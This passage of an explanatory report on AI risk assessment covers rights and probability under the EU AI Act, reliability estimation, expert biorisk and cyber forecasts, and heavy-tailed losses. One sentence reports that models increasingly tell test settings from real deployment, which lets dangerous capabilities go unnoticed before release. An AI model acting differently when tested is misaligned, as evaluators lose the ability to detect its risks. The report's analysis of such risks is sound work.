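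Huemer goes further and gives up absolute rights. He would assign each right a large but finite weight W, so that a probability p of violating it counts as p × W. Two equal risks then count twice as much as one. This is an expected-harm calculation with a heavier weight on rights, so a large enough benefit to other people can still outweigh the wrong. Some philosophers prevent this by capping the benefits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Saving any number of lives then can't justify killing an innocent person for certain, but saving enough lives justifies up to a 10% risk of doing so. The cap makes absolute rights compatible with probabilities, though someone still has to choose both numbers.

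### Hansson's right not to be exposed to risk

Hansson instead proposes that everyone has a defeasible right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning that good enough reasons can override the right. The question then becomes which reasons are good enough, and he tries out a series of answers.

A greater benefit to someone else isn't enough to justify exposing a person to a risk, because a factory could then poison its neighbours if its customers gained enough. But requiring that the exposed person receive the greater benefit would end road traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car journey. Hansson therefore looks at whole systems of risk-taking, where a pedestrian may also drive and people who live near one factory may use the products of another. Such a system could still put all the dangerous work on a lower class that gains only slightly from it, so his final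 condition is that the exposure must belong to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

For hazard A, the provider would have to explain what disabled applicants gain from a tool that wrongly rejects 4% of them, not just show that employers save money. It might be able to do so if human recruiters had wrongly rejected 8%, because disabled applicants would then be better off with the tool. They could still fairly ask why the provider hadn't fixed the remaining errors.

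The condition is vague, and Hansson calls it a preliminary proposal. "Advantage" has to be measured against a baseline, and a provider could choose an unusually prejudiced recruiter as that baseline. The judgment may also depend on when it is made. Before applying, a disabled person might accept a 4% risk in return for a quick decision. Afterwards, 4,000 people have lost a chance at a job so that many others could hear back sooner. Contractualists, philosophers who look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about whether to judge a risk from the position people are in before the outcome is known or after.

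Even so, Hansson's account is more useful to an assessor than a bare limit. He accepts that everyone imposes risks, but requires reasons for exposing the particular people affected. He also holds that an overridden right doesn't disappear. For a hiring tool, this would naturally mean that the provider and employer still owe wrongly rejected applicants an explanation and a way to get the decision corrected.

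### Proportionality and residual risk

Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also allows some interference with rights. Any limitation must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must genuinely serve a public interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others. It must also be proportionate, which courts usually take to mean that the measure works, that no less intrusive measure would work as well, and that the burden isn't excessive for the aim.

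The essence of a right can't be weighed against benefits. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice found that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromised the essence of the right to private life, so the benefits of such access could not justify the law.

Accepting a residual risk on a matrix is a different exercise:

| | Proportionality | Residual risk on a matrix |
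|---|---|---|
| What needs a justification | A limitation of a right | The chance of harm left after safeguards |
| Purpose of the measure | Must be legitimate and important enough | Doesn't affect the score |
| Less harmful alternatives | Rule the measure out if they work as well | Don't affect the score |
| Effect of a low probability | One consideration among several | Turns any hazard green on the example grid |
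| Who decides | Legislators, subject to review by courts | The provider, under its own criterion |

Article 9 of the AI Act slightly limits how far a low probability can excuse a rights violation. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, so a low-risk rating on a matrix isn't enough on its own to comply.

Article 52 mainly concerns EU institutions and member states, but other legislation applies many of the rights to private employers. Under the EU's employment equality directive of 2000, an employer may treat a disabled applicant differently if the job genuinely requires an ability the applicant lacks. The employer may also justify a neutral practice that disadvantages disabled people if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Rarity is not a listed defence, so an employer can't answer a discrimination claim by pointing out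 that its tool wrongly rejects only two applicants in a thousand.

### What the AI Act prohibits

For some practices, EU legislators didn't leave the weighing to providers at all. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits them outright. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows ten prohibitions after the changes of July 2026. Probability has a different role in each of these five:

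| Prohibited practice | Exception or condition |
|---|---|
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images | None |
| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability to distort behaviour | Prohibited if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to |
| Generating intimate images of identifiable people without consent | A provider is caught if this is the system's purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and safeguards are inadequate |
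| Live remote biometric identification by police in public places | Allowed where strictly necessary to find certain victims or missing people, prevent grave threats, or find suspects in listed serious crimes |

A company that scrapes faces can't defend itself by arguing that harm is unlikely, because nobody has to prove that harm will follow. For manipulative systems and intimate images, though, whether the prohibition applies depends partly on what is likely or foreseeable. The ban on intimate images took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

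Police who rely on an exception to the prohibition on live identification must consider the "seriousness, probability and scale" of both the harm they hope to prevent and the consequences for the rights of everyone affected. Legislators therefore made prohibition the default and allowed probability to count when police argue for an exception.

The Act treats hiring tools as high-risk and doesn't list recruitment among its prohibitions, so the provider in hazard A still has to decide what "combination of probability and severity" means.

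### Four ways to combine probability and severity

Gasiola and colleagues set out four ways to combine the two, and hazard A comes out differently under each.

| Reading | Method | Hazard A |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | Multiply probability by severity and add up the results | 4,000 times the harm of one rejection, so the answer depends on the number chosen for that harm |
| Balancing | Also count the system's benefits and the costs of regulating it | Employers' savings could outweigh the wrong |
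| Probability-first | Discard improbable hazards, then consider severity | Discarded at 0.2% per applicant, kept if the event is "someone this year" |
| Severity-first | Discard mild hazards, then consider probability | Kept if one rejection is a serious harm, discarded if it is minor |

The order matters because an assessor who discards a hazard at the first test never applies the second. Sorting by probability first would drop hazard B, the model that could help someone kill 100,000 people. Sorting by severity first would keep hazard B but drop the recruitment website that deletes 2 million applications one day late.

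Gasiola and colleagues favour a balancing analysis that considers severity first. They argue that expected risk can make an extreme harm look minor when its probability is tiny. They also find the severity-first order in the Act. Article 5 bans live biometric identification regardless of how probable harm is, and Annex III lists uses whose effects could be severe. A provider can argue only afterwards, under Article 6(3), that its system poses no significant risk. Considering severity first is also practical. Estimating a probability can mean going through billions of pieces of data, such as user logs, so a regulator with limited resources may want to do this only for systems that could do serious harm.

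The practical reason is the most convincing. Article 5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because live identification is practically certain to interfere with the privacy of everyone who walks past the camera. A legislator who multiplied probability by severity could therefore also have banned it. Whether the matrix understates a hazard also depends on the scale used, since hazard B looks minor on the example grid but not when measured in expected deaths.

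Hazard A shows how much a severity-first rule depends on the severity grade. If the assessor grades a wrongful rejection as severe, because EU law forbids it and most victims can't undo it, the tool goes on to the second test. There the assessor finds a 4% risk to each disabled applicant and 4,000 victims a year, and the provider has to act. If the assessor keeps the original grade of "minor", the tool never reaches the second test and nobody counts the victims. On a grid that multiplies likelihood by severity, a high likelihood could at least have turned the hazard amber.

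The rule therefore protects rights only if someone other than the provider can check the severity grade. The severity test will also exclude a serious harm that builds up from slight ones unless the assessor grades the whole sequence as one event.

### Can risk scores and rights be reconciled?

Some legal scholars doubt that any such rule can work. Gasiola and colleagues cite Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, and separately Raphaël Gellert, in connection with the objection that measuring the value of a fundamental right is a contradiction. If a right is a moral limit on what companies and governments may do, a lower risk score doesn't change what a company may do.

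Gasiola and colleagues answer that regulators have to sort systems somehow, unless they impose the same duties on all of them. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, offer a reconciliation based on legal argument. An assessor describes how people might use a system, moving from general scenarios to specific ones. For each scenario, the assessor asks whether the system would breach a legal duty and whether it would set back a right. The reasoning is defeasible, so a conclusion stands until a stronger argument defeats it.

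An assessment of a hiring tool might start from the conclusion that the tool must not reject someone because of a disability. A genuine job requirement could defeat that conclusion, but not if a reasonable adjustment, such as a screen reader, would let the applicant do the job. This reasoning doesn't require a score, but it doesn't give a provider with 50 systems a way to choose which one to examine first. Ferrigno and colleagues leave the formal model and the algorithms to future work.

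The reconcilers have the better case when the decision is about priorities. An inspector who can visit only ten companies should consider where violations are most probable, and doing so doesn't excuse violations elsewhere. But the sceptics' argument is stronger when a provider is deciding which risks to accept. A low probability may be evidence that the provider took care, but it isn't a reason why the people the tool wrongs should bear the harm.

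### The order of questions

An assessor can use probability without letting it end the inquiry too early. For hazard A, the questions would run in this order:

1. **Does the law prohibit the practice?** Article 5 doesn't cover hiring tools, so the assessor continues. If it did, only a legal exception could help, and a green score would be irrelevant.
2. **Would the system violate a right even when it works as intended?** A tool built to screen out disabled people would fail here. Hazard A is a fault in a tool with a lawful purpose.
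3. **How severe is the violation for the person it happens to?** The assessor grades it before seeing any probability and records the reasons.
4. **Would a less harmful design serve the same purpose?** If the tool would work as well without the feature that penalises disabled applicants, the provider should remove that feature, however rarely it causes a rejection.
5. **How probable is the violation for the people most exposed, and how many people will it wrong in total?** The answers are 4% and about 4,000 a year. The provider adds that total to the figures for its other systems.
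6. **Do the exposed people get a fair share of the benefits, and can they have a wrong decision corrected in time?** If disabled applicants gain nothing from the tool, or learn of the error only after the vacancy has closed, the provider shouldn't accept the remaining risk on the strength of a low probability.

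## Estimating a catastrophe that has never happened

An assessor can reach the 4% figure for hazard A, the hiring tool, by counting wrongful rejections. Counting doesn't work for hazard B, the general-purpose model that helps someone kill 100,000 people, because no such attack has happened. The assessor must still enter a probability in the register, and the colour depends on it. Hazard B is green at 1 in 20,000 a year, amber at 1 in 5,000 and red at 1 in 500.

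### What a clean record proves

The absence of attacks so far is weak evidence that one is unlikely. When an event hasn't occurred in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, as long as there were more than 30 patients. The rule works because the chance of n trials without the event, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when the event's probability p is about 3/n. The same rule gave the cautious figure of 3% for the hiring tool after a clean audit of 100 applications.

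For hazard B, a trial might be one model in service for one year. To show from the record alone that the probability is below 1 in 20,000 a year, a provider would need about 60,000 system-years without an attack. If 30 comparable models have each run for four years without an attack, the record covers 120 system-years and the upper limit is 2.5% a year, which scores 4 × 5 = 20 and is red. This record is therefore compatible with both the green rating and a probability 500 times as high.

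Because 2.5% is an upper limit, an assessor who entered it as the likely figure would be exaggerating the risk. But a much lower number would need evidence from outside the record. Even 120 system-years overstates the relevant experience, because the early years weren't trials of the same system. A new model can do things that a four-year-old one couldn't.

### Why more testing doesn't close the gap

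Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the usual requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

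Nobody can demonstrate that figure by running the software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years.

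Engineers usually fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experimental program and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the trend reached the target. The last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so each further improvement takes longer than the one before.

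Littlewood and Strigini also show that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program, and it then runs for some period without failing, the observer should give it only an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program even odds of another billion.

A development method's good record gives only limited confidence in the next product. If the method has met the target on all n of a team's earlier products, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next product also meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11/12, so the next product has about an 8% chance of falling short. Mathematical proofs of correctness apply to a formal description of the software, and that description may not match the world in which the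 software runs. Littlewood and Strigini accept that several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than any one of them, but still less than the target requires.

Reliability is easier to estimate for some systems. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for a system that receives one input a day in real use. If testers can run ten inputs a second, they could reach the one-in-a-billion level in about 16 months.

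Language models don't clearly qualify for this exception, even though a provider can send them millions of test questions. Tests support a failure rate only if they resemble real use and the tester can recognise a failure. People planning an attack would look for unusual wording that gets past the safeguards, and a tester can't tell from an answer alone whether it would have led to 100,000 deaths. Language models also pose a difficulty that aircraft software doesn't. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

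Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the debate after two decades. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment could be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone could prove. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how confident one wants to be.

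### When the argument itself is wrong

Without a sufficient record of past events, a provider has to argue for its likelihood estimate. It might reason that few people want to commit mass murder, that fewer still have the means, and that the model's safeguards would stop most of those. Multiplying its estimates for each step could give 1 in 20,000 or something far smaller.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out what such a number leaves out. It is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability also includes the case in which the argument has a flaw:

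P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. The report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second half of the formula then contributes one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure, so the report's calculation has almost no effect on the answer.

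A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2% of drug administrations, even though a life may depend on simple arithmetic. About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Risk assessors make arithmetic mistakes too, including in NVIDIA's sample register entry and the Turing Institute's proposal.

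The most extreme case comes from particle physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in Oxford that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Physicists have good reasons to think the collider is safe, but no human argument is reliable to one part in 10⁴⁰. The figure is the probability of disaster if the theory is right, and it leaves out the chance that the theory is wrong.

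How much does this matter for hazard B? Take the estimate of 1 in 20,000 and assume a 1% chance that the argument behind it is flawed. The answer then depends on the probability of an attack if it is flawed:

| Probability of an attack if the argument fails | Overall probability per year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.005% | 5, green |
| 1 in 100 | about 0.015% | 10, amber |
| 1 in 10 | about 0.105% | 15, red |

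The method's weak point is its extra terms. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to have accurate values for them, and the fallback probability is the harder one to judge. The formula is more useful for showing that an estimate is implausibly low than for producing a better one.

Doubt about the argument behind an estimate of one in a billion should raise the estimate, because the true probability could be far higher but only slightly lower. With an estimate of 40%, the true probability could equally be lower. A second argument that reaches the same conclusion from different data and assumptions reduces the doubt. If each argument has an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. A provider therefore gains more from a separate second analysis of hazard B than from adding another decimal place to the first.

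### Three experts and one cell

Experts may disagree enormously even when none of them has made an arithmetic error. Suppose three of them assess hazard B and the manager has no reason to trust one more than another.

| Estimate per year | Score | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5, green | 0.1 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5, green | 5 |
| 1 in 500 | 15, red | 200 |
| Average of the three (about 1 in 1,500) | 10, amber | 68 |

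The average is nearly 14 times the middle estimate, and the most worried expert's estimate accounts for more than 97% of that average. A manager who enters the middle estimate gets a green rating, one who enters the average gets amber, and one who enters the highest estimate gets red. The grid has no rule for choosing among them, and the final score doesn't show that the experts disagreed.

If the three experts' estimates deserve equal weight, their average is the right figure for calculating expected deaths. The middle estimate would stay at 1 in 20,000 even if the third expert said 1 in 10, so it ignores how high the risk might be. But averaging gives a lot of influence to anyone willing to name an alarming figure. It is more sensible to question the equal weights, by asking the experts for their reasons and checking how well they have forecast other things, than to discard the highest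 estimate because it is inconvenient.

### What the UK's matrix missed

A matrix entry can also hide a wide range of severities. The British government's National Risk Register plots each emergency at one point on a grid of likelihood and impact. For years that point represented a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of the event, and assessors excluded highly unlikely variations.

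In the 2017 edition, pandemic influenza was in the top impact category, with a possible 20,000 to 750,000 deaths. Emerging infectious disease had a separate entry, lower on the impact axis. Its scenario was an outbreak with several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths, on the scale of SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. Covid-19 was an emerging infectious disease, and more than 200,000 people in the UK died with it.

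The assessors did place a pandemic near the worst corner of the grid, and the Covid death toll falls inside the range they gave for influenza. But the public inquiry into Covid-19, in its first report in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had concentrated on influenza and on coping with its effects, and had given too little thought to stopping a different virus from spreading.

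The inquiry recommended that governments in the UK move away from relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. A House of Lords committee had already criticised this reliance in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021).

Rating a risk by a single scenario can greatly understate it. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 out of 100 new diseases reaching the country kill 100 people each and the other one kills 200,000. The average is about 2,100 deaths per disease, and the worst disease accounts for 95% of it. Losses like these have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are probable enough to dominate the average. An assessor who excludes the highly unlikely variations before choosing a scenario leaves most of the expected harm out of the estimate.

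The government's 2023 register replaces the entry for influenza with a general one for pandemics, and its entries describe variations on the main scenario. For hazard B, an assessor could similarly describe two or three sizes of attack, each with its own probability. An attack that kills 1,000 people may be much more probable than one that kills 100,000, and the two might call for different safeguards.

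### Breaking the catastrophe into steps

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the risk of accidents for which they had no record. They divided each accident into smaller events that do have records, such as a pump failing or a valve sticking. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to a 1975 US study of reactor safety. Its analysts worked backwards from a disaster to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and forwards from a first fault through the safety systems that might stop it. They then combined the probabilities.

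Probabilistic risk assessment depends on engineers being able to list the ways a reactor can fail. Nobody can write such a list for a model that millions of people use for whatever they like. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation by Wisakanto and others, in which assessors work through a structured catalogue of a system's capabilities, knowledge, access to tools and areas of impact. They trace paths from each feature to possible harms, and from harms back to the features that would enable them. The result is a band rather than a precise probability. This brings back some of the coarseness of a matrix, but the assessors have to write down the assumptions behind each band.

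The most detailed published numbers concern cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. In each, the expected yearly loss depends on four factors:

Expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

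The researchers estimated these factors first for attackers without AI and then for attackers with AI of a given ability, as measured by two hacking benchmarks. For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, they recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached. Each expert gave a best guess, lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence level for every factor, then discussed the answers with the others and estimated again. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, which was too much work to repeat for every scenario. For the rest, the researchers prompted a language model to answer as five different specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

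In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, the expected loss fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for attackers without AI. These ranges cut off the rare, expensive outcomes, which lowered the average.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the assumed AI became more capable. One expert gave a value that was a third of the starting figure, which they had apparently overlooked. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The humans' average lay above the middle half of their distribution because a few extreme possibilities raised it, as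 the 1 in 500 estimate does for hazard B.

Multiplying four factors also multiplies their errors, so if each factor is double its true value, the result is 16 times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They publish the numbers so that critics can say which factor they dispute, which is hard to do with a matrix cell marked "amber".

Treating the steps of an attack as independent can also make it look much less likely than it is. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a would-be attacker has a 10% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000. But someone who can complete the first step is probably better than average at the others. If their chance at each later step is 50%, the overall chance rises to 1.25%, or 125 times as much. Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem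 by asking for the probability of each step given success at the one before. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence, which is rarely justified, and that the work of modelling the links grows quickly as factors are added. Five factors have ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors have 45.

### Asking experts about biological attacks

Biological misuse is closer to hazard B, and the evidence on it is mostly carefully collected opinion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI came to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

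In another scenario, where AI let half of non-experts make a live influenza virus, the median answer was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% assuming that AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Answers like these are more useful than a bare score because they estimate how much safeguards would reduce the risk.

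Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The higher figure should therefore have applied from the start, based on the experts' own answers.

A later survey is a reason not to rely on the jump from 0.3% to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report on 77 forecasters: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The forecasters estimated the probability of a similar event in 2028, which could also qualify by causing $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, even though AI had by then passed the virology test. The earlier forecasts came from different people, so this result doesn't refute them.

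The forecasts varied widely, with a quarter of the forecasters putting the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. The middle half of the group therefore covers a 200-fold range. The lower figure happens to match hazard B's 1 in 20,000. On the example grid, well-informed people would rate this event anywhere from green to red. Their forecasts cover accidents as well as attacks, with or without AI, so they aren't direct estimates of the risk from one model. Nobody could check the median against experience soon, because by the rule of three it would take about 1,000 years without an outbreak to show that the risk is below 0.3% a year.

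Parry and colleagues could check the same forecasters' accuracy on a smaller question. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and some with language models as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language-model group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, though the groups of forecasters were small.

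Forecasters therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with laboratory work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about the much stronger models available at the end of 2026.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. This is encouraging, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, and people can converge without becoming more accurate.

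Choosing experts more carefully might not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 169 people's forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Accuracy over three years is the best check available, but it may not carry over to events that have never happened.

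Other researchers combine opinion with several kinds of evidence. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides an attack into stages with six parameters and draws on past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. Readers can then see which stages are based on history and which on judgement.

### Can anyone check these models?

Insurers can check a flood model against actual floods. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 specialists, found no equivalent check for models of AI catastrophes, since these models exist to help prevent the events that would test them. As partial checks, they suggest varying each input to see whether the result changes much, or building several models on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of a loss but still show that the same safeguard reduces it most, which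 is enough for many decisions.

These checks test whether a risk model is stable, but a stable model can still be wrong. Every risk model covers only the scenarios its makers thought of, so the total is more likely to be too low than too high. When language models act as the experts, the estimates of AI risk come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. There is no agreed best method yet, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the makers of the most advanced AI models to use "state of the art" risk modelling.

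When a choice is unavoidable, and doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough and contested estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument with the example of the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch without any large statistical trials to rely on. The argument applies to hazard B too, even if some readers conclude that nobody should put a probability on it. A provider that releases a model has acted on some view of the risk, whether or not it wrote one down. But that doesn't mean a rough estimate should be presented in the same way as a solid one.

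### Reporting the strength of knowledge

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has proposed showing the difference by having assessors state, beside each probability, how strong the knowledge behind it is. In a scheme he developed with Roger Flage, knowledge is weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, if reliable data are missing, if experts disagree, or if the phenomenon is poorly understood and has no trustworthy model. Knowledge is strong only if none of these problems applies, and cases in between count as medium.

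The entries for three hazards in the register could then read as follows, if the robot's figure comes from accident records and the hiring tool's comes from an audit.

| Hazard | Probability | Strength of knowledge | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: warehouse robot | 1 in 2 a year | Strong | Accident records for the same machine; engineers understand how it injures people |
| A: hiring tool | 4% for a disabled applicant | Medium | A large audit, but the applicants and the tool may change |
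| B: general-purpose model | 1 in 20,000 a year | Weak | No events, disputed assumptions, wide disagreement, untested models |

Hazard B is still green on the example grid, but a manager can now see that little knowledge supports that rating. Aven wants the strength of knowledge to affect the decision as well. If a risk narrowly meets the acceptance criterion, the organisation should accept it only when the knowledge is strong. If the knowledge is weak, the organisation should give the calculated probability little weight, even when it is far below the limit.

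The label is also a rating on an ordinal scale, and a provider could rate its own knowledge "strong". An outsider can at least challenge that rating by asking for the data or finding a qualified expert who disagrees. A more serious difficulty is that knowledge about any new technology is weak at first, so an organisation that automatically refused approval whenever knowledge was weak would never approve anything new.

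Littlewood and Strigini would express the doubt as a number too, for example 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. An assessor can calculate with a confidence level, and for aircraft software with a long test history it has some basis. For hazard B it would have to come from experts who disagree as widely as those in the biological survey. The word "weak", printed with the range of their estimates and the reasons for it, is more informative than a precise-looking confidence level.

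## Setting a limit for rare catastrophes

With better evidence, a provider could learn how probable hazard B is, but not how much probability is too much. Suppose experts somehow established that the general-purpose model has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of helping someone kill 100,000 people. Its expected harm is then 5 deaths a year, ten times that of hazard D, the warehouse robot. But that figure is a long-run average, since in almost every year nobody would die, and in a very rare year 100,000 people would.

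Experts disagree about whether the average is the right measure for such a hazard. Some economists argue that the average can be infinite for the worst catastrophes. Some philosophers worry instead that using an average lets far-fetched disasters outweigh everything else. Engineers still have to approve chemical plants and aircraft, and they mostly set numerical limits.

### When the worst cases decide the average

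The register assumes that an attack kills exactly 100,000 people, but a real one could kill many more. Statisticians often describe the sizes of disasters with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is 1, the probability of a loss greater than x is

P(loss > x) = 1 / x^α

The exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. When α is above 1, the mean loss is α/(α − 1), so it is 2 when α is 2 and 11 when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite.

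Adding up the contributions from successive ranges of losses shows how a mean can be infinite. With an exponent of 2, losses between 1 and 10 add 1.8 to the mean, losses between 10 and 100 add 0.18, and losses between 100 and 1,000 add 0.018, so the total soon settles. With an exponent of 1, the losses grow exactly as fast as their probabilities shrink, so each of these ranges adds about 2.3. Every later range adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit.

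An attack can't kill more than about 8 billion people, because that is the world's population. In the next table, an attack kills between 100,000 and 8 billion people, and the probability of an attack is still 1 in 20,000 a year.

| Exponent | Mean loss with no upper limit (smallest loss = 1) | Expected deaths a year from hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack kills exactly 100,000 | – | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
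| 1.1 | 11 | about 39 |
| 1 | infinite | about 61 |

Even when the probability is known exactly, expected harm can therefore vary twelvefold depending on how heavy the tail is. The tail exponent is hard to estimate from past disasters. If it is 1.1 and losses have no upper limit, the worst 1% of losses account for about two thirds of the mean, so the average of a few dozen past events will usually be below the true mean.

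### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that some catastrophes are worse than this, because the infinity returns however much data people collect. He called this result the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It concerns how much a society should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the distant future.

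1. **Extra consumption is worth more to the poor.** Economists measure how much more with a coefficient of risk aversion, for which Weitzman considers 2 plausible. At that value, an extra unit is worth four times as much to a society that has lost half its consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%.
2. **Future consumption is uncertain.** Weitzman works with its logarithm, so that each step down the scale is a fixed percentage loss. If people knew how widely the outcomes were spread, and the spread followed a normal bell curve, the average value of an extra future unit would be finite.
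3. **Nobody knows the spread.** People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, starting from a prior belief that rules out no value, however large. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into one with a heavier tail, called Student's t.
4. **Value grows faster than probability shrinks.** In that tail, probability falls only as a power of the distance from the centre, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. Suppose the power is 10. Going twice as far out, from 10 units to 20 on the logarithmic scale, makes an outcome about 1,000 times less probable but makes an extra unit about 485 million times more valuable.
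5. **The average is infinite.** More data raise the power in step 4, but an exponential eventually overtakes any power.

Taken literally, this result means the society should give up almost everything it has to guarantee slightly more for its descendants. Weitzman avoids this conclusion by putting a floor under consumption, below which people die. He derives the floor from how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If a life is worth 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. But a whole civilisation might be worth 1,000 times yearly consumption or more. At 1,000 times, the floor drops to 0.1%, where an extra unit of consumption is a hundred times more valuable than at the 1% floor. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer depends on a number that nobody can measure.

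### Nordhaus's and Millner's replies

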